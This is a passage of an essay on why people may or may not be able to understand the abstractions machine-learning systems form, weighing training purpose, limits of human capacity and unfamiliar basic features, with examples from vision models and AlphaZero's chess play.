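Differences in training objective clearly affect what machines represent as similar, but they probably don't matter most for whether people can understand those representations. In the vision studies, people could understand why a network put lizards near leaves or relied on a watermark once they knew what it had learned to do, much as Barsalou's students could make sense of an odd list once they knew about the Mafia.

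Limits of capacity are harder to overcome by explanation, because telling someone the purpose of a plan does not give them more memory or let them search more continuations. An abstraction that suits a machine with a large memory may contain more distinctions than a person can use, as with the two delivery robots that had the same reward but differed in how easily they could track a parcel's colour. The chess results fit this, since AlphaZero and the grandmasters had nearly the same purpose but very different capacities for search. But more capacity does not always make a machine's abstractions less like people's. Larger vision models have generally matched the brain better, at least up to a point.

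Missing basic features could be a more serious obstacle. The grandmasters already knew every piece and most of the ideas in AlphaZero's plans. Nobody has run a comparable experiment with a machine whose basic features correspond to nothing that people perceive or have words for. Today's vision models may not be such machines. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reports that reweighting and mixing a network's existing features in a simple way made its similarity judgments considerably more human. The network already had many of the features it needed for human-like judgments but weighted them differently.

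Purpose could still matter indirectly, by influencing the features a machine uses as building blocks. A machine that learns its own features will tend to learn ones that help it earn its reward. If its purpose were far from any human one, and people had not selected the data it learned from, it might learn many features that no person has needed. Explaining the purpose would then not be enough, because the explanation would have to refer to things the listener had never distinguished. The fourth step of the argument would be partly right in such a case, but the obstacle to understanding would be the features. Two machines with the same strange purpose could therefore differ in how hard they were to understand.
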